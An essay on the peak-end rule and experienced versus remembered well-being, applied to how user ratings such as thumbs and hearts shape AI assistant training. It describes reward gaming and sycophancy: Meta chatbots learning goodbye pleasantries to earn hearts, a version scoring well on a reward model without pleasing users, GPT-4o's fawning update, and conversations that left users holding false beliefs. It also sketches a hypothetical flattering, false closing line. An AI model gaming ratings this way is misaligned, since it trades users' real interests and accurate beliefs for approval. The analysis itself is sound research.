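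The effect on whether patients returned is less certain. Over about five years, 53 per cent of those with the milder ending came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. After the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what it found, the odds of returning were 41 per cent higher with the milder ending, with a plausible range of 2 to 96 per cent.

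### Choosing more pain

The long cold-water trial was a dominated option, meaning that the alternative was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It contained all the pain of the short trial plus half a minute of milder pain. To explain why people chose it, Kahneman and colleagues propose that people judge an episode by a representative moment, assembled from a few instants such as the worst and the last. Adding mild pain at the end increases the total pain but makes the representative moment milder.

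In an earlier experiment, Varey and Kahneman showed people series of discomfort ratings, supposedly taken every five minutes during someone else's unpleasant experience. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less bad than 2, 5, 8. The longer series has more total discomfort (19 against 15), but its peak and final ratings average 6 instead of 8.

Most of the students in the cold-water study knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but this barely influenced their choice. One muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues doubt that any of them would have kept a hand in the water if someone had offered a towel after 60 seconds. The students chose the trial they remembered as easier, which is normally a reasonable way to choose. Someone deciding which of two assistants to open also has to rely mostly on how they remember earlier conversations.

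The table applies the rule to invented conversations of four equally long turns, with the user's feeling at each turn rated from 0 to 10.

| Conversation | Feeling at each turn | Total | Plain average | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 9 | 18 | 4.5 | 9 |
| B with the best turn earlier | 3, 9, 3, 3 | 18 | 4.5 | 6 |
| B with better early turns | 5, 5, 5, 9 | 24 | 6 | 9 |

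Conversation B might be one in which an assistant suggests three spreadsheet formulas that fail and then a fourth that works well. Conversation A felt better in total, by 24 to 18, but the peak-end rule predicts that the user will remember B more fondly, by 9 to 6. B scores higher because its best turn is also its last, so it counts as both the peak and the end. If that turn came second instead, the remembered scores would tie at 6.

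### How well the rule holds

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from earlier research. The peak-end average had a correlation of 0.58 with people's later judgments, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in them. Duration had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted later judgments about as well as the peak and end did.

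This matters for conversations A and B, because someone who remembers the plain average will prefer A. The cold-water experiment can't show which rule people follow, because half a minute of milder pain lowers both the plain average and the final rating. Either rule leads people to choose the dominated trial, since neither accounts for how long the pain lasts.

The 2003 colonoscopy trial gives some support to the plain average as a predictor of remembered discomfort. Average pain correlated with remembered discomfort at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the worst pain and 0.33 for the final pain. If worst and final pain were uncorrelated, the best combination of the two would reach about 0.55, and a moderate correlation between them would lower that figure. Duration correlated with remembered discomfort at only 0.10. The evidence for duration neglect is therefore stronger than the evidence that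 peaks and endings have special weight.

The rule also seems to work less well when an experience mixes good and bad feelings. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual-reality film in which the viewer is an android. Two scientists celebrate bringing it to life, then one kills the other and unplugs the viewer. The students divided the film into segments and rated how each had felt. Straight after the film, the rating of the most positive segment best predicted their overall rating, accounting for 42 per cent of the variation. About a week later, the average of all the segments was the best predictor, at 46 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for peak and end together. These gaps are uncertain with only 40 students, and the segments were rated from memory, so the study compares two kinds of recollection.

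*From Experience to Memory* also cites a study of holidays in which peaks and endings predicted people's memories after three weeks but not after seven. In *When the parts of the sum are greater than the whole*, a study of a musical show at a theme park, the peak-end rule failed for the whole show but held for individual episodes. If conversations behave similarly, the rule may describe memories of ten minutes spent on one problem better than memories of a month with a companion chatbot.

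The peak-end rule may not apply to small pleasures. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tried to reproduce earlier findings in three experiments with 988 people aged two to 97 and did not find the effect. But Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, did find it in daily life. They compared more than 130,000 ratings that 1,889 people gave during their days with the same people's later judgments of the whole period. Peaks and endings had a disproportionate influence on those judgments, but its extent depended on how broadly the researchers defined a peak or an ending and on whether the later question was general or specific.

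### Search sessions and chatbots

Some evidence about software comes from web search, where people often need several queries to finish a task, so researchers ask how satisfied they were with the whole session. According to *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024), user studies have found a recency effect, meaning that the latest queries influence satisfaction more than earlier ones. In one comparison, measures that give later queries more weight matched users' satisfaction better than the other session measures did.

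The last query in a search session may be the one that found the answer, so a user who gives it extra weight could be judging correctly whether the search succeeded. A session's length is also informative, since someone who finds what she needs at the first attempt has no reason to search again. In the colonoscopy trial, by contrast, the extra minute had no medical purpose, so it could affect patients' memories but gave them no evidence about the quality of their care.

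There is little evidence about chatbots, and much of it comes from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams building bots that chat with the public. *Tartan* (2018) trained a model on 15,576 conversations to predict the rating each user gave at the end. The model's typical error was 1.44 rating points when given only the first half of a conversation, 1.24 with only the second half, and 1.04 with the whole conversation. The second half therefore gave more information about the rating, but *Tartan* points out that the first half followed a more fixed structure, and that a breakdown that makes a user leave always falls at the end.

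Studies of conversation length don't settle whether users neglect duration. Ratings in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), a study of another Alexa Prize bot, rose with the number of turns and then dropped off, perhaps because the bot ran out of new things to say. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) reports that some measures of what the bot and user did at each turn tracked ratings more closely than the number of turns did. People talk for longer to a bot they like, so length and ratings can be linked even if length has no effect on memory. Testing for duration neglect would require an experiment that varies the length of the conversation.

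A single bad reply may greatly lower how people rate a whole conversation. In *SENSE-7* (2025), participants in 695 conversations rated an AI's empathy turn by turn and again after the conversation. Overall ratings were more than a standard deviation lower in conversations with at least one poor turn. That would fit the peak-end rule if the poor turn was the most intense moment. But a poor turn also lowers the average rating across turns, and a generally unempathetic conversation is more likely to contain one.

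None of these chatbot studies directly compares the peak-end rule with the plain average. To do so, some would also need to measure a different outcome, which is how people judge the conversation afterwards. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), for example, predicts people's happiness after a chat from how far the sentiment of each of their messages departed from expectation. Happiness after a chat can differ from a judgement of the chat itself, since someone can feel low after talking about a bereavement and still think the conversation went well.

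When people are asked for a rating probably matters too. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) notes that psychologists have found that people give extra weight to both the first and the latest information they receive, and that the latest has more influence when they judge immediately. Asking for a rating as the user leaves is therefore likely to strengthen the effect of the ending. Personality also affects ratings, and *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) found that more agreeable people rate their conversations more highly. Randomly assigning users to versions of an assistant would even out this difference between versions, but would not remove any shared bias towards endings.

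### What training on these ratings would reward

Suppose a developer trains a reward model to predict whole-conversation ratings, and users' ratings follow the peak-end rule exactly. Conversation B then gets a score of 9. If the assistant improves the first three turns from 3 to 5, as in the last row of the table, the user's total rises from 18 to 24 but the score stays at 9, so training would not favour the better conversation. It would favour saving the best suggestion for last, since a conversation with a 9 in the second turn gets a lower score than one with a 9 in the fourth.

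The score would also reward a warm closing, which is much easier to produce than a correct formula on the first attempt. After a failure that felt like −6, an apology that still felt like −3 would raise the score from −6 to −4.5, even though the user had spent longer feeling bad. An assistant usually can't tell which reply will be the last, because the user decides when to stop. Training might therefore make it end every reply as though the conversation were over, with a compliment or encouragement. Meta saw something similar in 2025 when it trained a chatbot to earn heart-emoji reactions from users, and the chatbot learned to use affectionate closings.

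Wasted time would not lower the rating in itself. An assistant that solved a problem in three turns, which the user experienced as 4, 4 and 8, would score 8. So would one that took nine turns, with eight 4s before the final 8. A plain average would score the slower assistant slightly lower, at 4.4 rather than 5.3, because the extra turns felt worse than the last one. It would not penalise padding that felt as good as the rest of the conversation. Adding up the scores for each turn would not fix this, because pleasant padding raises the total regardless of what else the user could have done with the time.

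Real ratings follow the rule only partly, so training on them would still give some credit for better early turns. The choice between the two rules could matter for training even though they predict memory about equally well. Those predictions were for ordinary experiences, where a high peak usually comes with a high average. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so it could produce conversations in which the peak and the average differ widely, as they do in B. If people remember peaks and endings rather than averages, their ratings would then stay high while the average feeling fell.

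A developer could check for this before using the ratings by randomly splitting conversations into four equal groups. The assistant would add a friendly closing line in the first group, correct a known weakness in its early replies in the second, do both in the third, and change nothing in the fourth. If the closing line raised whole-conversation ratings as much as the correction did, a reward model trained on those ratings would reward both changes equally.

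## Should an assistant serve the experiencing self or the remembering self?

A friendly closing line can make a user remember a conversation more fondly without changing how the rest of it felt. Memory experiments can't show whether that is good for the user, because the answer depends on what counts as good for a person. Kahneman described the problem as a conflict between the experiencing self, which is the person as they feel from moment to moment, and the remembering self, which is the same person looking back. An assistant serves the first by aiming at experienced utility and the second by aiming at remembered utility.

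*Living, and thinking about it* (Kahneman and Riis, 2005) describes a music lover who is listening to a long symphony when a scratch near the end of the disc makes a shocking noise. People in his position often say that the noise ruined the whole experience. Kahneman and Riis reply that it could ruin only the memory, because half an hour of pleasure had already happened.

### The argument from experience

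The argument for serving the experiencing self runs as follows:

- A person's well-being consists in how their life feels to them.
- Every moment of feeling counts, including moments the person later forgets.
- Memory misreports those moments.
- So when memory and experience disagree about which of two episodes was better for someone, we should overrule memory.

The cold-water experiment is good evidence that people misremember how bad an experience was. Kahneman and colleagues suggest this happens because animals use remembered feelings to decide what to approach and what to avoid, and natural selection favours survival over a pleasant life. Rats that have received repeated electric shocks show more fear if the shocks were stronger, but not if they lasted longer. People neglect duration too, but they agree that it matters once someone draws their attention to it. So a person who prefers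 the longer ordeal because they remember it as milder is making a mistake by their own standards.

It is also hard to deny that forgotten moments count, at least when they are painful. Suppose a hospital saved money by operating without anaesthetic and then giving patients a drug that erased the memory. Hardly anyone would say the patients had lost nothing.

Hedonism, the claim that well-being consists only in feeling, is more doubtful, and Nozick's experience machine is an objection to it. Without hedonism, the argument shows only that memory is a poor guide to how an episode felt, and other things about the episode may matter too.

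### The argument from memory

The argument for the remembering self starts from the part that memory plays in people's lives:

- People plan, choose and tell the story of their lives from memory.
- Memories can last for years, while the moments themselves vanish almost at once.
- People care about the story of their lives as well as about the moments.
- So what is good for a person is largely what they will be glad to look back on.

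Kahneman and Riis estimate that a psychological moment lasts up to three seconds, which gives a 70-year life more than 500 million of them, nearly all of which disappear. They also cite a holiday study in which people's wish to repeat a trip depended on how much they remembered enjoying it. The enjoyment they reported during the trip did not predict this.

People choose by memory, but that doesn't make memory the right standard. The amnesic patient had no memory that would lead him to avoid the toaster that shocked him, yet the shocks still hurt. How long a memory lasts doesn't give it much weight by itself either, because a person spends very little of that time thinking about it. The argument for serving the remembering self depends mainly on people caring about their life story. A desire theorist would take that seriously, but would also ask how much people care about the story compared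 with the moments.

### A holiday that leaves no memories

In a thought experiment about the two selves, Kahneman asked whether you would still choose your ideal holiday if you were going to lose every photograph and memory of it at the end. A blog essay, *The Unreliable Narrator*, quotes a later version that also includes the question of how much you would pay for such a holiday compared with a normal one. The blogger first wondered whether to go at all.

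Even someone who cares only about feelings should pay somewhat less for a holiday she will forget, because remembering a holiday is pleasant. Suppose a week away raises her mood by three points for 112 waking hours, a gain of 336 (points multiplied by hours). Suppose also that remembering the trip would raise her mood by three points for ten minutes a month over the next ten years. That is 20 hours, a further gain of 60. Without the memories she would lose 60 of the total 396, so she should pay about 15 per cent less. If she would rather stay at home than take a trip she will forget, she may value memories for more than the pleasure of recalling them, give no weight to a week of her own happiness, or find the idea of amnesia frightening.

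In the first study of *Preferences for experienced versus remembered happiness*, Mogilner and Norton (2018) asked 1,145 Americans to choose between happiness felt from moment to moment and happiness felt on looking back. They randomly varied the period people were asked about. For their life as a whole, 79 per cent chose moment-to-moment happiness, as did 65 per cent for the coming year, 48 per cent for a single day and 49 per cent for a single hour. People who chose experience mostly said that they wanted to live in the moment, while those who chose memory mostly said that they wanted happiness to last or that they treasured their memories.

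Impatience doesn't explain the difference. In another of the studies, people chose much the same way for an hour in the last year of their life as for the next hour. How long the period seemed did affect choices. When students chose for a week's holiday, 77 per cent of those who had seen the week on a one-month calendar, where it looked long, preferred moment-to-moment happiness, compared with 60 per cent of those who had seen it on a calendar of the whole year.

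These were forced choices between two descriptions, with no indication of how much happiness each would bring. They still count against the idea that people mainly want good memories, but they are less useful to a developer, because a conversation usually lasts minutes and people split evenly when asked about short periods. Short periods add up, though, so an assistant that favoured memory in every conversation could, over the years, give people a kind of life that most of them say they don't want. If a calendar can shift the preference by 17 percentage points, some people may not have had a settled view before they were asked.

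### A longer procedure with a better ending

The doctors in the colonoscopy trial prolonged the procedure, without telling patients, to improve their memories of it. The extra minutes of discomfort were a small harm to the experiencing self but a benefit to the remembering self.

The trial doesn't separate the two standards completely, because a milder memory can also improve later experience. It might spare a patient an evening of dread before the next examination, or make her more willing to attend one that finds a cancer early. To test memory alone, suppose that a patient will never need another colonoscopy and will hardly ever think about this one. Adding three minutes of discomfort to improve her memory of it then looks pointless. A doctor could describe the trade-off beforehand, and some patients might accept it. Their consent, rather than the improved memory, would then be a good reason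 to go ahead.

### Lives that improve and lives that decline

*Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) compares two lives with equal total well-being. One begins with a deprived childhood and years of struggle, then leads to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines into misery. Velleman thinks most people would judge the improving life to be better. He doubts that anyone reads a biography's chapters on a happy childhood and concludes that its subject is already "fifteen years to the good", as readers could if only the total mattered.

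Velleman imagines a politician who knows nothing about his own life and has to choose between ten years of success in his thirties and ten in his fifties. The politician would probably be indifferent, but he would care whether the success came at the end of a long climb or just before a fall. So Velleman does not think later years simply count for more.

Velleman's explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. If a politician campaigns for years and wins high office, the campaigning was worthwhile. If he instead wins the lottery and retires, it was wasted, even if he feels just as well off from then on. Velleman makes a similar point about two people who each have ten bad years of marriage followed by happiness. One works through the trouble with the same partner, and the other divorces and remarries. He thinks the first person may have the better life, although both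 are equally well off every day.

Velleman says that the improving life is better because of how its events are actually related, not because it makes a better story to tell, so his argument doesn't favor the remembering self. If the politician wrongly came to believe that his campaigns led to his lottery win, his memory would be more satisfying, but his efforts would still have been wasted. On Velleman's view, a person has an interest in being well off at particular moments and a separate interest in having a good life, and no formula converts one into the other. Neither self can then be the final judge, because how someone feels at a given moment doesn't reveal how that moment fits into the whole life, and a memory of the whole can be wrong.

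Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* describes a hedonist reply, that people make mistakes when they compare the two lives. A middle-aged reader, for instance, may look mainly at the second half of each life, where the person whose life is improving really is happier. Velleman considers a related suggestion, that people secretly assume adult joys and miseries to be more intense than those of children. He answers that people asked for their reasons would be more likely to say that an improving life is better than a worsening one. That restates the preference without justifying it.

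Kahneman and Riis offer a counterexample in which a 60-year-old woman was much happier in one decade than in another. They see no compelling reason why it should matter whether the happier decade was her thirties or her forties. But they don't say what happened to her, and Velleman agrees that timing alone doesn't matter. A later book chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, disagrees with him more directly, arguing that the story of a life affects how well the life goes only when it affects the person's experience.

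Philosophers also disagree about whether moments and lives need the same kind of assessment. Owen King's *Pulling Apart Well-Being at a Time and the Goodness of a Life* distinguishes how someone is faring at a time from how good their life is overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Bramble that only the whole-life assessment makes sense, and a response by Bradley. If Bramble is right, the question of how well off a user was during one conversation has no answer.

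### How Kahneman's view changed

In the 1990s, Kahneman treated memory mainly as a biased measure of experience, but he had withdrawn that position by 2005. He and Riis wrote that people's evaluations of their lives matter in their own right, because they influence decisions and because people "care deeply about the narrative of their life". They had no general answer to what well-being is when experience and evaluation diverge. For comparisons between countries, they favoured experience. They thought most people would consider a country of cheerful people who said they were dissatisfied better off than a country of satisfied people who were usually sad or angry. Within a single country, they thought dissatisfaction could sometimes matter more than mood, because it leads to social movements.

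Kahneman still had sympathy for the experiencing self. In a talk that the forum post *TED Talks* describes, he spoke of the "tyranny of the remembering self". By 2018 he had become convinced that most people want to be satisfied with their lives, and he told the newspaper Haaretz that they care about the story they tell about themselves. In the same interview, which Mitrouchev quotes, he called momentary happiness "an asset that I think is important but most people aren't interested in". Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy* gives one of his reasons. His research found that time with friends makes people happy, but people pursuing long-term goals don't necessarily make time for it.

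A colleague's tribute in Economics Observatory's *Wellbeing policy* says that Kahneman came to see life satisfaction as the best measure. But in 2022 Kahneman himself said that he had given up on happiness as the solution without adopting life evaluation in its place, and that the problem had left him baffled.

His argument depended on a claim about what people want, for which the evidence is mixed. Most of Mogilner and Norton's participants preferred to experience happiness over the course of their lives. In 2022 the behavioural scientist Paul Dolan told Kahneman that about 60 per cent of a few hundred of his students chose life satisfaction over being happy from day to day. The two questions differ, because being satisfied with one's life is not the same as feeling happy when remembering it. Dolan also pointed out that people make many mistakes about what will make them happy, so their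 goals may not be a good standard.

Even if Kahneman was right about what people want, his change of view doesn't support training an assistant on ratings of remembered conversations, because he was talking about satisfaction with a whole life. Someone can remember every conversation with an assistant fondly and still be dissatisfied with how she has spent her time.

### A manuscript, a closing line and a bereavement

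Suppose a man sends an assistant the first three chapters of his novel and asks whether they are ready for literary agents. The assistant judges that the story doesn't start until page 60. Telling him will spoil his evening, but he may be grateful a year later.

A developer who measured the writer's feelings only until the end of the conversation would favour praise, but one who counted all his later experience might favour criticism. If the criticism lowers his mood by four points for three hours, the loss is 12 point-hours. If it also spares him 40 rejections, each of which would have lowered his mood by one point for an hour, it prevents a loss of 40. Someone who gives priority to the remembering self would support the criticism too, provided that the writer comes to value it. The two views differ if he gives up the novel that night but later remembers the assistant with respect for having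 been frank. He would then remember the criticism favourably, even though it may only have made his experience worse.

The assistant doesn't have to resolve that disagreement to tell him the chapters aren't ready, because he asked and that is the honest answer. It still has to decide how gently to say so and whether to mention one fault or 30, and here the two views may favour different replies. Someone who sides with memory would take particular care to end on an encouraging note, while someone who sides with experience would try to make the whole reply easier to read. If he had asked only for a spelling check, the assistant could honestly leave out a verdict on the plot, and it would have to judge whether he would want one.

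In the second case, a woman spends 50 minutes on a tax form, 40 of them wasted because the assistant misread a rule. The assistant could end by saying that they had made great progress together. Suppose this would not improve her mood at the time but would make her remember the session more fondly.

Someone who sides with experience has no reason to add the line and would have reason to leave it out, because the user will rely on her memory when she decides whether to use the assistant for next year's form, and a flattering memory could lead her to waste another evening. Someone who sides with memory would add the line and find it hard to explain what is wrong with it, because they judge the session by the memory that the line distorts. Under either view, the assistant shouldn't add the line, because it would be dishonest to misdescribe what happened. The assistant could still be warm while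 telling the truth, for instance by congratulating her on finishing the form and acknowledging that its mistake wasted 40 minutes of her time.

The choice between the selves makes the most difference in the third case. A widower talks to an assistant for 20 minutes every night for 100 nights. Each conversation raises his mood by three points while it lasts, but a year later he hardly remembers any of them. The conversations gave him 33 hours of relief, or 100 point-hours of experienced utility, but almost no remembered utility. Because memory neglects duration, 100 nights would add little more remembered utility than ten. It would be strange to make the conversations more striking for a grieving man, but someone who sided with memory might want the assistant to do that.

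Experience seems the better guide here, for the same reason that patients should have an anaesthetic even if they will forget the operation. But the rest of his day counts too. If the conversations replaced phone calls with his sister, they may have made his experience worse overall. On Velleman's view, it also matters whether those nights helped him recover or helped him put off recovering. Honesty limits what the assistant can say to him, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should keep talking to him. If he asks whether his wife was in pain when she died, the assistant can reassure him that she wasn't only if it has good reason to think so.

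### Counting memories as experiences

One compromise is to treat remembering as another experience and include it in the total. Kahneman and colleagues do this with the safari and its slide shows. Kahneman and Riis apply the same reasoning to graduating from college. People look forward to graduation for a long time and often think about it afterwards, so the total includes how it makes them feel at those times, with no extra weight on the moment itself.

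Treating remembering as part of experience handles several of the cases well. It explains why a holiday without memories is worth less but still worth having. It lets us count the dread that a milder memory of a colonoscopy might prevent, and weigh the novelist's bad evening against his later satisfaction. It also gives a developer a single thing to measure, how people feel at random moments, since they will be remembering during some of them.

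But the compromise counts a memory only while someone is thinking about it. Suppose the novelist finishes his book, is proud of it for 30 years, and thinks about it for ten minutes a month. His pride counts for 60 hours. He might say he wanted to have written a good book, and that this matters to him even when his mind is on something else. The compromise also treats true and false memories alike. If the woman never has to fill in another tax form, and the assistant's false closing line gives her a pleasant recollection, the line counts as a small benefit. And the compromise can't distinguish a life of rewarded effort from a life of wasted effort if the two feel the same from day to day, including when they are remembered.

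The compromise is therefore a more complete version of the argument from experience, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks more than feeling matters. A developer could still use it for the widower, because in those conversations he mostly wants relief. It is a worse guide for the novelist, who asked for the truth about his book.

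## What a thumbs rating on a single answer measures

The novelist could say in a year whether frank criticism was worth a spoiled evening, but developers seldom ask. They can instead collect his thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, which he gives within a minute if he gives one at all.

A thumbs rating mixes several things. Suppose a man pastes in his mother's blood test results and asks whether he should worry. The assistant calmly explains that one value is a little high, which is common at her age, and suggests three questions she could ask her doctor. He clicks thumbs-up.

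The click partly reflects relief, because he was anxious before the reply and feels better after it. He would feel just as relieved if the reassurance were wrong. The click also reflects his judgment of the answer's quality. He can't read a blood test, which is why he asked, so he can tell that the explanation is clear but not whether it is correct. He is also predicting that the three questions will be useful at his appointment. And he may be saying thank you, as he would to a nurse.

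Mood and politeness can also affect a programmer's rating of a script, but she can run the script before she rates it. Her thumbs-up can therefore give the developer evidence of how well the script worked, which is missing when a user rates an answer before being able to try it.

### The people who don't click

Both of them also had to decide to rate the reply, and most people don't. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about one reply in a thousand. If some kinds of reply make people more inclined to click, the ratings can favour an answer that helps fewer people.

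In an invented example, 20,000 people ask why their printer has gone offline. Half get answer A, which is two curt lines. The other half get answer B, which contains sympathy, a longer explanation and good wishes for the day.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose printer now works | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of them who click thumbs-up | 1% | 2% |
| Thumbs-up | 70 | 100 |
| People whose printer still doesn't work | 3,000 | 5,000 |
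| Share of them who click thumbs-down | 1% | 0.5% |
| Thumbs-down | 30 | 25 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of all ratings | 70% | 80% |

Answer B gets more thumbs-up than answer A and a higher share of positive ratings, although it leaves 2,000 more people without a working printer. The ratings are honest, but most people who get a curt answer that fixes their printer don't rate it, and people are less likely to complain about a friendly answer. A larger sample would show the same result with greater statistical confidence. If everyone rated the answer they got, 70 per cent of A's ratings would be positive, compared with 50 per cent of B's.

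Paid raters who compare two answers have to choose one each time, whereas users can skip a thumbs rating. A thumbs rating also lacks a second answer for comparison, but that seems to matter less than the missing ratings. Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, deleted one answer from each pair at random, and labelled the remaining answers good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on full pairs. Every remaining answer had a label, however, so the test didn't measure the effect of missing ratings.

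### Four biases in Meta's thumbs data

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta developed a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions, with the stated aim of raising engagement. They tested new versions on randomly chosen users for a week at a time. They measured breadth, which was how regularly the average user engaged during the week, and depth, which was how much people engaged when they engaged at all.

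Nobody can calculate engagement from the text of a reply, so the team trained models to stand in for it. The main one was a preference model, which learned from trained annotators who compared two replies and chose the more engaging. The team also tried a set of smaller models, most of which estimated the chance that a real user would do one particular thing after a reply:

- continue the conversation within ten minutes
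- react with a thumbs-up
- react with a heart
- react with a thumbs-down
- write feedback about the reply

A model of this kind counts a missing rating as a lack of approval, so it would score answer A at 0.7 per cent and answer B at 1 per cent. Nie and colleagues used only the models for continuing and for thumbs-up. In a small study, both models' rankings of chatbot versions largely matched the preference model's. But the team decided against training the chatbot directly to raise its predicted thumbs-up rate, because they had found four biases in the data.

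First, users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and then reacted to the concrete answer that followed. If a user asks what to buy her father for his birthday, "What does he enjoy?" may be the best reply, but she gives the thumbs-up to the list of presents that comes later. The thumbs-up model therefore learned to score long answers above clarifying questions.

Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the model could learn to reward pleasantries. This bias differs from the peak-end rule, which describes how endings affect memory. It would exist even if people remembered every turn perfectly, because it comes from when they click.

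The other two biases come from the context of the reply. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict ratings from the type of request. The model also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

The type of request and the user's earlier mood are fixed before the assistant replies, so they can't make one possible reply score higher than another. They do make the score less informative, because the model can use them to predict clicks fairly well while learning little about replies. Long answers and pleasantries are more dangerous in training because the assistant can add them to raise its score. Nie and colleagues don't report the size of any of the four biases.

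Ordinary disagreement between raters did much less harm. In one test, three annotators judged each pair of replies. A preference model trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair predicted the annotators' unanimous verdicts correctly 71 per cent of the time. Training only on unanimous verdicts did no better. Random errors average out, as the usual formula for learning from preferences assumes, but errors from users' habit of clicking a rating when they say goodbye do not.

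The team still used the thumbs-up model, together with the preference model, to rank several chatbot replies to the same message. They then trained the next version of the chatbot to copy the best ones. This method optimizes for the thumbs score less strongly than reinforcement learning would.

### Version 12

The preference model trained on user traffic also misjudged the twelfth version of the chatbot. It favoured the new replies over the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, while successful versions usually scored between 50 and 65 per cent. When users tried version 12, breadth of engagement rose by only 0.05 per cent and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. The preference model for conversations with Meta's own testers had favoured version 12 in only 43.7 per cent of comparisons. The team now treats a gap like that between the two models as a warning, and tries to keep scores below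 65 per cent.

The 70.7 per cent comes from a model of annotators' choices, not from thumbs ratings. Version 12 shows that a chatbot can learn to score well on a reward model without pleasing users, even when the reward model's training data are carefully collected. It doesn't show that thumbs mislead. Nie and colleagues cite version 12's failure as one reason for not training directly on thumbs, which would carry the same risk and add the four biases.

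They measured success by engagement throughout, so when they call the thumbs data biased, they mean that it is a poor guide to making chats more engaging. They did not test whether it tracks anything else that is good for users.

### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues, also at Meta, had already trained versions of the company's general assistant to earn heart reactions, which Meta calls "love" reactions. The CharacterFlywheel team decided against this kind of training.

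The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. Among new users, they compared first-day reactions with whether the person was still active in the second week, controlling for the number of requests made on the first day. When the share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8 per cent higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. If half of new users normally stay, one extra heart in every ten replies corresponds to about 52 per cent staying, and one extra thumbs-down to about 48 per cent.

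These are correlations, so they don't show that earning more hearts makes people stay. Someone who likes the assistant on the first day will probably both give hearts and come back. Coming back is evidence of decision utility, so the result links clicking a heart to another choice and doesn't show how either relates to people's feelings or lives.

The team trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate at which users gave hearts. The team then trained three new versions using scores for hearts, helpfulness and safety, with a different weight on the heart score in each, and tested them on real users.

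| Weight on the heart score | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The versions trained to get hearts became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. One answered a greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." At the highest weight on hearts, the assistant sometimes said goodbye at every turn to a user typing gibberish.

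Unlike in version 12, where the score rose but users were unimpressed, the reward model here correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. But the assistant became less helpful by the helpfulness model's estimate, and predicting hearts more accurately would not have prevented that.

The 28 per cent increase is also small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts to 128 in every 100,000 replies. The altered assistant also wrote the replies that got no heart, and we can't tell from the extra hearts what the users who read those replies thought of it.

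Han and colleagues noticed that people gave hearts to factual answers they believed to be correct, and that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. They concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone may be much of what the user wants, so a heart may reflect a real benefit. But a heart would reflect the same warmth in the reply about the blood test, where the man needs the facts to be right.

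### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew the update after users complained that the model had begun to fawn on them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this to having "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI explained in a second post that it had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). It called this an early assessment and said each change may have played a part, so the thumbs data may be only partly to blame.

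Thumbs ratings also helped the update pass testing. Before a release, OpenAI tries a new version on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much they use it. Some expert testers had felt the new model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but favourable results from users persuaded the company to launch it. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up should do well in a test that partly counts them, so the test was bad at catching this fault, however many users took part.

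OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback so that it gives heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A thumbs rating can't measure long-term satisfaction because users give it right after reading the answer.

### When users approve of being misled

Fawning annoyed enough people to cause a scandal, but subtler agreement may not annoy anyone. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when a conversation risked distorting their beliefs, moral judgments or actions. This finding comes from more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, not from the 1.5 million conversations in the main study.

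Ratings fell below average once users showed signs, often expressions of regret, that they had acted against their values, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. One group of about 50 conversations in the main study involved people who had come to believe, for example, elaborate conspiracy theories. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and most still believed what they had been told. One wrote, "thank you for saving the day Claude".

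Deception is a more serious form of the blood test problem. A user can mark down an answer only for faults she notices, and she doesn't notice a successful deception. Collecting ratings over a longer period would help when she comes to regret a message, but it might never help when she goes on believing something false.

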